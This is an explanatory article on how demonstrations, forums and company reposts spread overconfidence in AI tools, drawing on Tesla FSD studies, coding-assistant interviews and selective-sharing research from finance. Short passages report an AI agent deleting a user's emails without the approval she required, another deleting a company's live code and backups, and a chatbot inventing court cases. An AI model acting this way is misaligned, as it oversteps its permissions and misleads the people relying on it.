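# How user communities spread overconfidence in AI systems

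## What overconfidence in an AI system is

Overconfidence in an AI system means expecting it to succeed at a given task more often than it does. People often learn what a system can do by seeing a demonstration (a video, screenshot or post that shows the system performing a task), reading a forum thread, or asking in a group chat. The people who exchange experiences of the system in these places make up its user community. A user community can spread overconfidence because a viewer sees the system succeed at somebody else's task and has to guess how it will do at their own. Communities also correct overconfidence, and sometimes they spread excessive distrust.

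Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 software developers about tools that generate code. One decided to try GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, after watching a YouTube video of "somebody actively working with it" and thinking "that's how it would work for me too". The video showed Copilot helping with another person's code, and the developer then used it for their own web application, which had several components. The developer reported no problems, and nobody counted how often Copilot's suggestions were right in either project, so it is unclear whether they expected too much. Another interviewee clearly expected too much of Tabnine, a similar tool, after an online post claimed it had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file. When this developer used Tabnine, it mostly finished lines, and they stopped using it.

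### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for such cases comes from research on older machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed psychology and engineering research on people who work with autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. More simply, trust is a user's belief that a system will do a task well when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer, merging code into a shared program, or taking their eyes off the road.

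Earlier authors had used the word "trust" for beliefs, intentions and reliance itself. Lee and See put these in sequence. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude toward it, the attitude shapes the intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other motives for relying, including saving time and exploring what a system can do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity of a task changed people's reliance but not their trust.

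This makes trust hard to measure. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers commonly measure both well-judged trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often a user follows the AI's predictions. The count alone can't distinguish users who believe the answer from users in a hurry. What people say about their reliance may also not match their behavior. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 drivers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. One driver, who used it for at least 90 percent of their driving, said "I wouldn't say I rely on it".

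Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in a machine matches its capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities, which they call overtrust, leads to misuse, as when the crew of the ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, and their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

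When a task has clear successes and failures, measuring calibration means comparing how often the user expects the system to succeed with how often it does. A user who expects 95 correct answers in 100 and gets 80 is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and gets four times as many errors as expected (20 instead of 5).

A gap of that size can lead a user to skip checks that would save time. Suppose that checking an answer takes 5 minutes and catches any error, while repairing a missed error takes 50 minutes. At the 5% error rate the user expects, skipping the check loses an average of 2.5 minutes per answer, so checking looks wasteful. At the true rate of 20%, skipping it loses 10 minutes, twice as long as checking takes. A well-calibrated user has a sound idea of how much checking to do but still doesn't know which answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets the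 stricter standard that people should rely on an AI's recommendation when, and only when, it is correct.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a similar trade-off mathematically. A worker with limited capacity divides it between effort on each project and the number of projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, total output rises as the AI improves. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws effort too fast, and over a certain range a more capable AI then leads to a worse joint result. Underrating the AI slows the gains without reversing them, because the worker spends more effort on each project than it needs. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from workplace measurements, but they give a reason to expect one error to do more harm than the other.

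### One task and one version at a time

A system's average success rate doesn't show how far a user should trust it on a particular task. A chatbot might succeed 98 times in 100 at polishing emails and 62 times in 100 at finding legal precedents. A user who does both equally often and expects 80 successes in 100 from each is right about the average, but overconfident by 18 points about the precedents, where an error could lose them a case, and underconfident by 18 points about the emails. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows the capabilities of each function instead of the system as a whole.

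Experts can be overconfident too. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, whose job concerns making AI systems do what people intend, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. For weeks it had handled a small "toy" inbox well, suggesting what to delete and waiting for her approval. On the real inbox it deleted messages without asking. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier material to save space, and that her instruction to wait got lost. "I got overconfident", she wrote in a reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had weeks of first-hand success as evidence, much more than a video offers, but it came from a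 smaller inbox, and she had no reason to think the difference in size was important.

It is easy to confuse a system's ability, which is what it can do at its best, with its reliability, which is how often it does so on the task at hand. One successful demonstration proves ability but shows almost nothing about reliability. If a system succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, a person who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one success to film. High reliability can mislead too. A driver who had crossed some intersections "a hundred times" with Full Self-Driving told Mukherjee and colleagues that the car behaved the same way "98 times" and then did something different "out of the blue". The driver was speaking loosely, but at that rate somebody who crosses such an intersection twice a day would meet a surprise about every 25 days, and could stop watching during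 the long uneventful stretches in between.

One person can therefore overestimate and underestimate the same product. Someone may underestimate how hard a mathematics problem a current chatbot can solve, yet accept its account of a tenancy law without checking it. Telling this person that AI is better or worse than they think would correct one belief but make the other less accurate.

A user's belief about a system can become accurate or inaccurate because the system changes. If last year's version gave 80 correct answers in 100, a user who expected 95 was overconfident. If this year's version gives 95, the same belief is accurate. A colleague who rightly expected 80 and has not checked since now underrates the system by 15 points. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for keeping up with such changes. Some drivers deliberately try to keep up. One in Mukherjee and colleagues' study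 described having to "restart each trust again" after software updates, relearning what the car could and could not do.

Users can make one of these distinctions and miss another. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022, recruiting them through online communities. Drivers treated Autopilot, the established system for highways, differently from FSD Beta, the unfinished one for city streets. Forty-six described taking their eyes off the road or otherwise failing to monitor Autopilot. The study found no such complacency with FSD Beta, which one driver had overridden 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Yet 48 drivers had used Autopilot on roads or in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it. Some did not know its limits, some were testing them, and others had seen it work there and kept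 using it.

### Driver assistance, chatbots and coding assistants

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. They are Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The driver has to check both the traffic and the car's response to it, which one of Mukherjee and colleagues' interviewees compared to having "almost 2 sets of drivers". Errors show within seconds, but the driver may have even less time to act. Tesla warned FSD Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving with Autopilot engaged, and the car went through a stop sign at 60 to 70 miles per hour without braking. According to TechSpot, McGee later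 said he had believed the system would brake for an obstacle.

Chatbots answer questions and draft text on almost any subject. Their users must check whether the facts are true, whether the sources exist and whether the advice fits their circumstances, but they often lack the knowledge to do so, which is why they asked the chatbot. An error may surface weeks later or never. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and it invented court cases. The problem emerged because Avianca's side could not find most of them, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had not reviewed the citations because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years, so he relied on the chatbot indirectly. The judge fined them $5,000, as Fortune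 (2023) reported. Hundreds of court decisions now involve such fabrications, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

Coding assistants range from tools that complete a line to coding agents, which write, run and change software with little step-by-step direction. The user must check that the code does what they wanted, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, and that it creates no security holes. Users of agents must also check which files and systems the agent can reach. The time it takes for an error to show varies more than with the other products. Users notice immediately if a program won't run, but a security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for months. An agent can also do its damage before anyone has read any of its work. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes an agent that took nine seconds to delete the live code of PocketOS, a company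 that serves car-rental businesses, along with the backups.

### From one user's experience to another's reliance

Overconfidence spreads between users in six steps. First, someone uses an AI system. They may then post about the experience, though successes and failures may not be equally likely to be made public. A company, an influencer or a recommendation algorithm may amplify the post. A viewer infers from it how the system will perform for them, then relies on the system accordingly. Finally, a failure, another user's account or an official warning may correct the viewer's belief.

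A 2016 case shows the early links. That April, Joshua Brown of Ohio posted a 41-second video of his Tesla avoiding a collision and said he was "VERY impressed". Twelve days later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter. Brown died the following month in a crash while using Autopilot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was 'very impressed'* (2016). Because Brown made the video himself, his confidence came from his own driving, and his death is not evidence of what the video's viewers later did.

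Lee and See proposed that a person's initial trust may rest on indirect experience such as gossip. They argued that the influence of such experience depends on the strength of the social ties and on whether the person can connect other people's situations with their own, but added that very little research had tested this for automation. In later interviews by Mukherjee and colleagues, ten of the 17 drivers named YouTube as a source of information about Full Self-Driving, though the researchers found several participants through social media, which probably raised that share. Experimenters have also used video to create misplaced trust on purpose. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), some participants first watched ten clips in which an automated car handled every situation safely. They then watched twenty more, in which it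 failed once, four times or six times depending on the condition. Anyone who took the first ten clips as a fair sample would have expected the car to succeed every time, which was 30 percentage points above its actual success rate in the six-failure condition.

Correction is the least dependable step. One developer in Cheng and colleagues' study watched a video of both successes and failures with Kite, another code-completion tool, then lowered their expectations and planned around its limits. The developer whom Tabnine disappointed abandoned it instead. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that such avoidance can follow when trust falls. Direct experience may also fail to correct overconfidence. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with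 the tools of that time, yet still believed afterwards that they had saved time. A user with that mistaken belief can sincerely post a success story. The developer who took up Copilot after watching a YouTube video also became a source for others, staying up until about seven in the morning to prepare a video of what it had done for their own project.

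## Why successes are posted more often than failures

People who judge an AI system by other users' posts see only the experiences that somebody chose to share. Suppose that users give a chatbot 1,000 tasks and it succeeds at 900 of them. If they post 5 percent of the successes and 1 percent of the failures, the feed contains 45 successes and 1 failure. Even if every post is honest, the success rate in the feed is 97.8 percent, compared with the chatbot's actual rate of 90 percent.

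The share of successes, or of failures, that users make public is the posting rate. If a system succeeds with probability p, and users post successes at the rate a and failures at the rate b, the share of successes in a large feed is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Failures can also be overrepresented. If users post 1 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures, the same 1,000 tasks lead to 9 success posts and 5 failure posts. The success rate in the feed is then 64 percent, although the chatbot succeeded at 90 percent of the tasks. A newcomer who believes the lower figure will trust the chatbot too little.

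A viewer who knew both posting rates could correct for the distortion. In actual use there are 9 successes per failure, and selective posting multiplies this number by a/b. When users post successes five times as readily as failures, the feed contains 45 successes per failure, and dividing by 5 recovers the true 9, a success rate of 90 percent. A viewer who wrongly guessed that users post successes only twice as readily would get 22.5, or 95.7 percent. In practice viewers have to guess, because the feed doesn't show how many attempts went unposted.

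| Success rate in use | Success rate in the feed if users post successes five times as readily | Success rate in the feed if users post failures five times as readily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95.2% |

When users are more likely to post successes than failures, mediocre and excellent systems look similar. Two tools with success rates of 80 and 99 percent can appear less than 5 points apart in the feed, so someone choosing between them learns little about which one fails more.

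A feed can also contain no failures. If each of the chatbot's 100 failures has a 1 percent chance of reaching the feed, there is a 37 percent chance that none does. Users may also unknowingly post failures as successes. If they overlook half of the 100 failures, they will post on average 47.5 apparent successes, including 2.5 unnoticed failures, and 0.5 recognized failures. The apparent success rate in the feed then rises to 99 percent. Overlooked failures are a bigger problem with chatbots than with driver assistance, where errors are easier to notice.

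### What people tell others about their own results

A feed full of successes might mean that users prefer to share successes, or only that the system usually succeeds. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) points out that researchers can't separate these explanations unless they know what people could have shared. Researchers rarely know this about AI users, but they sometimes know it about traders, because brokers and trading firms record every gain and loss.

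Lane, Lim and Uzzi (2020), in *Biased information transmission in investor social networks*, studied 66 professional day traders at one firm, who made more than 2 million trades and exchanged more than 1 million instant messages. Whenever a trader mentioned a stock they had traded that day, the researchers checked which of the stocks the trader had traded so far were in profit. Traders were 13 percent more likely to mention a stock they had gained on than one they had lost on. The bias was stronger in messages to close contacts.

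That supports the chatbot example's assumption that people share successes more readily than failures, but the difference is much smaller than the example assumed. If AI users posted successes 1.13 times as readily as failures, instead of five times, a true success rate of 90 percent would appear as 91 percent in the feed. However, the traders were sending messages of about six words to colleagues, and people who write for strangers may be more selective.

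Amateurs also talk more when they do well. *Facebook Finance* (Heimer and Simon, 2015) examined 3,117 currency traders on a social network that took their results directly from their brokers, so traders couldn't hide losses from the researchers. When the value of a trader's portfolio rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the trader became about 5 percentage points more likely to contact others. One trader made $72,303 in a week and sent messages to 128 people, more than twice as many as the week before. Heimer and Simon could see when people sent messages but not what they wrote, so they don't know how many messages mentioned the gains.

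A common explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to look good to others and to oneself. *On Braggarts and Gossips* (De Angelis, Bonezzi and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation in four experiments. In one, students described either the class in which they had done worst, which was meant to threaten their self-image, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then told a listener about an experience with a product or service. Among those who talked about their own experiences, the threatened students told more positive stories. In another experiment, people with low self-esteem were more willing to share their good experiences than their bad ones, while people with high self-esteem showed no such difference. Self-enhancement may therefore explain why some people post mainly successes, though it may not apply to everyone.

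It is less clear how much pride affects what AI users post. A developer who gets an impressive program out of a coding agent can take credit for the instructions, and can blame the product if the program fails. Admitting a failure may then be less embarrassing than admitting a bad trade, unless other members of the community blame the user. One Reddit thread in the collection behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is titled "Most AI coding failures are requirements failures, not model failures". Users who expect that answer may keep their failures to themselves, but one title doesn't show how often people who report failures receive it. Posting rates also depend on factors other than pride, such as the effort of writing a good post and whom companies choose to test a product early.

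### How risky choices spread when nobody prefers risk

Selective talk can change what people do as well as what they believe. *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2018) presents a mathematical model of investors who follow either an active strategy, with widely varying returns, or a passive strategy, with steadier ones. Pairs of investors occasionally meet at random, and one may tell the other about their latest return.

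The sending function gives the probability that an investor reports a return R:

s(R) = βR + γ

The constant β measures how much more readily people talk when they have done well, and γ measures how readily they talk whatever the result. The receiving function gives the probability that a listener who hears the report adopts the speaker's strategy:

r(R) = kR² + mR + c

Here m measures how much listeners treat a past return as a guide to the future, k measures the extra attention they give to extreme returns, and c is the chance that they copy the speaker regardless of the return. All five constants are positive. Listeners don't adjust for the returns they never hear about.

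The probability of conversion is the probability that the speaker reports the return, s(R), times the probability that the listener then adopts the strategy, r(R). Both factors rise with the return, so their product is convex, meaning that each further increase in the return raises the probability of conversion by more than the last. This happens even if listeners pay no extra attention to extremes (k = 0), because multiplying two rising straight lines gives an R² term.

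A small example shows why this favors risk. Let s(R) and r(R) both equal 0.3 + R. A passive investor whose return is always zero converts a listener with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. An active investor who gains 20 percent half the time and loses 20 percent half the time also averages zero. The probability of conversion is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, after a gain and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, after a loss. The average is 13 percent, so the active strategy spreads faster. It would still spread faster if every return were 3 percentage points lower, because the average would be 11.3 percent.

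Listeners in this example respond to the returns they hear about, and the active strategy produces more of the high returns that people report and copy. It spreads even though nobody likes risk, and nobody needs to know what variance is. *Social Transmission Bias in Economics and Finance* (Hirshleifer, 2020) compares the listeners to moths, which fly into flames because they evolved to navigate by the moon, not because they love fire. If listeners pay extra attention to extremes, strategies with rare but enormous gains spread especially well.

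The evidence on how listeners respond is mixed. Heimer and Simon found that currency traders traded 20 percent more when their peers had positive returns, and that their peers' losses did not deter them. The 128 people who heard from the trader with the $72,303 profit increased their trading from 1,707 trades to 2,148 the following week, without becoming appreciably more profitable. But the professionals whom Lane and colleagues studied were more likely to act on a close contact's losses than on the contact's gains, though only when the contact had a history of strongly favoring gains in what they shared. The professionals had apparently noticed this bias and corrected for it, whereas someone watching a stranger's video has no such history to judge by.

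The model's central assumptions fit AI tools fairly well. People who get striking results have a reason to show them, and viewers generalize from single cases, like the developer who watched a video of Copilot and expected the same results. If the model applies, an erratic tool that sometimes does something astonishing would attract more new users than a steady tool that is equally useful on average. This is a prediction by analogy, since the evidence for the model comes from finance.

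Other assumptions in the model fit AI badly. Investors who follow the same strategy in the model face the same odds, so a speaker's return is at least a small sample of what the listener can expect, but two people who use the same chatbot may face very different odds. AI users also may not know whether an answer is right, whereas investors know their returns. And investors in the model only choose whether to adopt a strategy, while AI users also decide how carefully to check the results.

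The model also has no way for a report of a loss to make anyone leave the speaker's strategy. Such a report only persuades fewer listeners to join it. But AI users do give up on tools that disappoint them, and a well-known failure can put off people who have never tried the tool.

### Failures that go viral

People talk about other people's failures differently from their own. In experiments by De Angelis and colleagues, threatened students told more positive stories about themselves than other students did, but more negative stories about someone else. The researchers argue that this is because both kinds of story make the teller look better. When the story was about someone close to them, threatened students made it more positive instead.

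This would help to explain why embarrassing AI failures spread so widely. Few users want to announce that they cited invented court cases, but thousands of strangers can repeat the story of Steven Schwartz, who did. Summer Yue described her own mishap with OpenClaw, and other people then shared the story.

Emotion also affects what people share. Berger and Milkman tracked which of the 6,956 articles on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008 made the paper's most emailed list. Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones overall. But an article one standard deviation above average in the anger it provoked was 34 percent more likely to make the list, compared with 30 percent for awe. Sad articles were less likely to make it. The researchers attribute the pattern to arousal, since awe and anger stir people to act and sadness does not.

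They also tested anger by having 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. In one version, the staff seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay. Readers of that version rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for a milder version in which the airline offered to help. Amusement had a similar effect in another experiment. An agent that wipes out a company's live code can make people angry, and a chatbot's absurd answer can make them laugh, but a summary that leaves out an important point does neither. The failures people share are therefore likely to be more dramatic than those a new user typically meets.

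Each round of sharing changes the ratio of successes to failures again. In the example at the start of this section, users posted 45 successes and 1 failure. If readers then repost failures ten times as readily as successes, the reposts contain 4.5 successes per failure, a success rate of 82 percent, which is below the true 90 percent. People who read users' own posts may therefore think the chatbot is almost faultless, while people who see only the reposts may think it is unreliable.

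Like a viral success, a viral failure is weak evidence because nobody knows how many attempts it came from. If people use a chatbot 10 million times a day and it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses, somebody could post any of 100 such mistakes every day. Where the stakes are high, one screenshot may be reason enough to check, but it doesn't show how rare the mistake is. The screenshot can also keep circulating after a new version stops making the mistake.

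### Praise and complaints in AI forums

Negative Reddit posts about AI systems outnumbered positive ones in one study, which does not support the idea that AI communities mostly share successes. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 posts from 20 forums about chatbots and the companies that make them, covering October 2022 to December 2025. Among posts that mentioned a single system, a language model classified 38 percent as negative, 20 percent as positive and 42 percent as neutral. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's systems rose from 27 to 46 percent over the period, while the share about Anthropic's fell from 49 to 27 percent between late 2023 and late 2025.

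Many negative posts were complaints about prices, usage limits, downtime or the removal of a model people liked, rather than reports of failed tasks. The largest change in any topic came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, when the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. Most of these users were asking why they could not yet use the real-time voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated, not complaining about the quality of the model's text. A newcomer could learn from their posts which features were available, but not how often the model made mistakes.

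Even if every negative post described a failure and every positive post a success, the count would not be enough to work out how readily users post each outcome. There would be about two posted failures for every posted success. Users would produce that ratio by posting failures 17 times as readily as successes if the system succeeded 90 percent of the time, or about twice as readily if it succeeded half the time.

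Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, found a more even balance. They classified 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums and found that 31 percent expressed trust in generative AI, 26 percent distrust and 41 percent neither. The lead for trust is too small to be reliable, because a language model labeled the full set. In the 2,227 posts labeled by people, 979 expressed distrust and 812 expressed trust. Personal experience was the main reason people gave for both attitudes, and few mentioned discussions on social media. This is weak evidence against the influence of user communities, because people who learn about AI from other users' posts may never write one.

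Both studies left out posts without text, and many demonstrations are videos or screenshots. People may go to a text forum mainly when they need help, and make a video mainly when they have something impressive to show, so failures could dominate on forums and successes in videos. Reviews can have gaps too. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) sorted user reviews of coding assistants by topic and found 43 comments on the accuracy of suggestions but only 5 on failure at complex tasks. A reader with a complex task would learn little from such reviews, favorable or not.

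### What a flawless record proves

A long run without a failure looks like better evidence than a short clip. Suppose a driver posts a video of a 2,700-mile trip in which they never had to take over from the driver-assistance system. If the system fails with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. If each mile counts as a trial, the bound for this trip is 3/2,700, or one failure every 900 miles.

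At that rate, somebody who drives 30 miles a day would have to take over about once a month. But the rate is an upper bound, not a best guess. The clean trip fits one failure in 100,000 miles much better than one in 900, and it practically rules out one in 100, so dismissing it as meaningless would also be a mistake. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million miles takes far more evidence: 3 million miles without a failure. For a chatbot, 30 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

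The rule works only if the trials resemble the conditions that the viewer will face. Ninety trips along the same quiet road are weaker evidence about city traffic than their mileage suggests. The rule also fails if people post a record because it is clean. Suppose 20 drivers set out on 2,700-mile trips in cars that need help once every 900 miles on average. Each driver has about a 5 percent chance of finishing without taking over, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will. If only drivers with perfect trips post their videos, viewers will probably see a flawless record from a system that needs help three times per trip on average. A driver who announced the trip in advance and posted the result whatever happened would give viewers much better evidence.

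## How companies select and repost users' demonstrations

Users decide what to post about an AI system, but the company that makes it can influence what they have to show and how many people see it. It can choose who gets early access, improve the system first where influential users test it, repost favorable clips, and pay creators. The fullest evidence on the first three practices is about Tesla, while most reporting on payments is about chatbots and coding assistants.

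### Choosing the first users

Tesla released FSD Beta to about 1,000 selected customers in October 2020, according to *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022). Nobody could apply, and Tesla did not publish the criteria it used to choose members of its Early Access Program. In 2021, Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* described the members as investors, fan club presidents and others who had publicly declared their loyalty to the brand. Most also posted referral links and earned benefits such as free charging when somebody used them.

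Members signed a confidentiality agreement with Tesla, and several confirmed its wording to Vice. It barred them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. Tesla warned them that many people wanted the company to fail, and encouraged them to "share on social media responsibly and selectively" and to "consider sharing fewer videos". The wording Vice published did not forbid members to show failures, and some members showed them.

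In September 2021 the YouTuber Galileo Russell posted a video of a Tesla's five attempts to drive itself beneath Seattle's monorail, where the supports stand in the middle of the road. At one point the car swerved toward pedestrians in a crosswalk, and Russell braked and took the wheel. Taylor Ogan, who owns a hedge fund, posted that moment on Twitter, where it went viral. Russell then deleted his video, which had given viewers a rough idea of how often the car failed on that road. He said that Tesla did not want testers sharing all of their clips and that he would be "more selective with what I post".

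Testers also leave out footage for more mundane reasons. Rafael Santoni, another tester, said he left out at least 90 percent of his testing time because publishing it would be too much work. Most of the testers who declined to talk to Vice said they did so because they were afraid of losing access to the software, which would also be a reason to leave out an embarrassing clip.

In August 2022, Musk openly pressured a tester not to criticize the software in public. James Locke, the founder of a Tesla owners' club and one of the first testers, had tweeted that the latest version of the software still needed a lot of work. Musk replied that Locke had asked to join the early test group, so "publicly criticizing something he had asked for is wrong". Locke apologized, and two days later he called the software "amazing". Hetzner points out that Musk never objected to effusive praise.

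Tesla had good reasons to run such a program. Early users find faults, and enthusiasts volunteer for work that other carmakers pay trained safety drivers to do. Musk argued that a version without problems would already have been released to everyone. One tester told Vice that people might see a months-old video of a bad drive and never look at the technology again. But testers can report faults to engineers without hiding them from the public, and an old video of a good drive can mislead viewers too. While Russell was praising version 10, Kim Paquette in Rhode Island had to intervene several times a minute in an 18-minute video. She wrote that the new version was failing at tasks the software had managed before.

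The program also gave critics their best evidence. Tesla released no data on FSD Beta's performance at the time, and David Zipper, a visiting fellow at Harvard, shared the video of Russell's near miss to warn about the danger to pedestrians. More than 100,000 owners had the software by August 2022, so Tesla's choice of its first users explains much less about the videos people post now.

### Better performance on influential users' routes

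Tesla's Full Self-Driving software may have worked better for some well-known testers than for their viewers. Business Insider reported this allegation in July 2024 after speaking to more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one anonymously. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* summarizes the report. Three workers with direct knowledge said Tesla had a system for prioritizing data from the drivers most likely to share their experiences online. Workers called these drivers "VIP" users and sometimes put their data in a separate queue for the annotators, who review clips from customers' cars to help train the software.

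John Bernal, a former Autopilot analyst and test driver, and three unnamed former workers said they knew when they were handling data from Elon Musk's car and had been told to treat it with care, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's FSD Is Biased Towards Influencers And Elon Musk*. Annotators were usually rated on speed, but Bernal and two of the others said their managers told them to take more time over Musk's clips, which also went through an extra round of checks.

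Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, had used FSD Beta for more than two years and found that it performed worse in Quebec and the northeastern United States than in videos by influencers, who were mainly in California. Several other owners made similar complaints on Tesla forums. One of them suggested that the difference arose because California has more Teslas and therefore supplies more training data. The owners' experience fits both that explanation and special treatment of influencers, so we can't tell from their experience how much difference any special treatment made.

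If the allegation is true, a YouTuber's videos can mislead viewers even when they include every drive. Suppose that the system finishes 98 percent of drives without help on the YouTuber's routes and 90 percent elsewhere. A viewer who expects 98 percent on other roads will see 10 failures in 100 drives instead of 2. If the YouTuber is five times as likely to post a success as a failure, the success rate in the videos will rise to 99.6 percent. A viewer who corrected perfectly for this selection would still estimate 98 percent, which is too high for their own roads.

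Some of the workers defended the practice, arguing that content creators push the system to its limits, so their drives contain difficult situations that engineers need to fix. This answers the criticism only to the extent that the fixes work elsewhere. If fixing the car's behavior at one awkward intersection also improves it at all similar ones, other owners soon get the performance they saw in the video. Electrek accepts that there are valid arguments for the priority system, but objects that Musk repeatedly told people to watch these videos and used them to sell FSD.

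### Reposting customers

On May 14, 2024, Gregory Magno, a division chief at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), emailed Tesla about seven posts on the company's X account. In each post, Tesla had shared or endorsed a customer's story or video and added its own comment. NHTSA published the email that November as an attachment to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter about FSD crashes in poor visibility.

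| Tesla's post (2024) | What the customer described or showed | Tesla's comment | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Hands off the wheel in a parking lot with pedestrians | "Navigating a parking lot & avoiding obstacles" | 87,300 |
| April 4 | Hands off the wheel during a U-turn at a dead end | The car waited "for pedestrians & dogs" | 76,600 |
| April 11 | A 13-mile trip to the emergency room during a heart attack | FSD "helped owner get to the hospital" | 1.6 million |
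| April 18 | FSD could help aging drivers continue driving | The goal is "to eventually enable anyone to go anywhere" | 830,000 |
| April 26 | A driver had not seen why the car was waiting at a green light | The cameras are "never getting distracted or tired" | 16 million |
| May 6 | A 50-minute drive after a sporting event | "$99 / month" | 4.8 million |
| May 7 | Hands off the wheel except to answer the car's warnings | FSD "can help reduce fatigue" | 50.3 million |

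Magno wrote that such posts might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or "Robotaxi" even though it needed their constant attention. At a briefing on April 15, Tesla had already emphasized to the agency that it used its owner's manual, the car's display and a YouTube video to tell drivers to stay vigilant and in control. Four of the seven posts came after that briefing.

The YouTube video had 212,500 views, while the seven posts together had about 73.7 million, nearly 350 times as many. The comparison is rough, since people may scroll past a post without playing its video, and one post accounts for two-thirds of the total. But it supports Magno's point that social media reaches far more people than owner's manuals do. He acknowledged that Tesla could communicate with the public as it saw fit, but he called the posts "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm for a new product" with cautions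 about its use and asked Tesla to revisit its communications. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment on the email, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Was Told to Temper Robotaxi Fervor Months Before US Probe*.

The email is firm evidence of what Tesla posted but much weaker evidence of the effect on drivers, because Magno gave his judgment of what viewers might conclude and reported no measurements of their behavior.

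Tesla now attaches cautions to at least some of its customers' stories. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) describes a driver who developed severe chest pain on the way from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama. His son used the Tesla app to redirect the car to a hospital, and doctors reportedly said this had probably helped save the man's life. Below the story, Tesla advises anyone with such symptoms to pull over, stop and call 911. That is sound advice, but the man survived without following it, and readers may remember his story better than the disclaimer.

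Tesla has also continued to feature older drivers. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old woman who can use FSD to run errands and visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote states that the driver must remain attentive and ready to take over. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported Musk's written claim that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told her that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems would make such drivers "a poor backup for the software". Both men have an interest in the matter, and individual stories can't settle either claim without crash rates for older people who drive with FSD and for similar people who drive without it.

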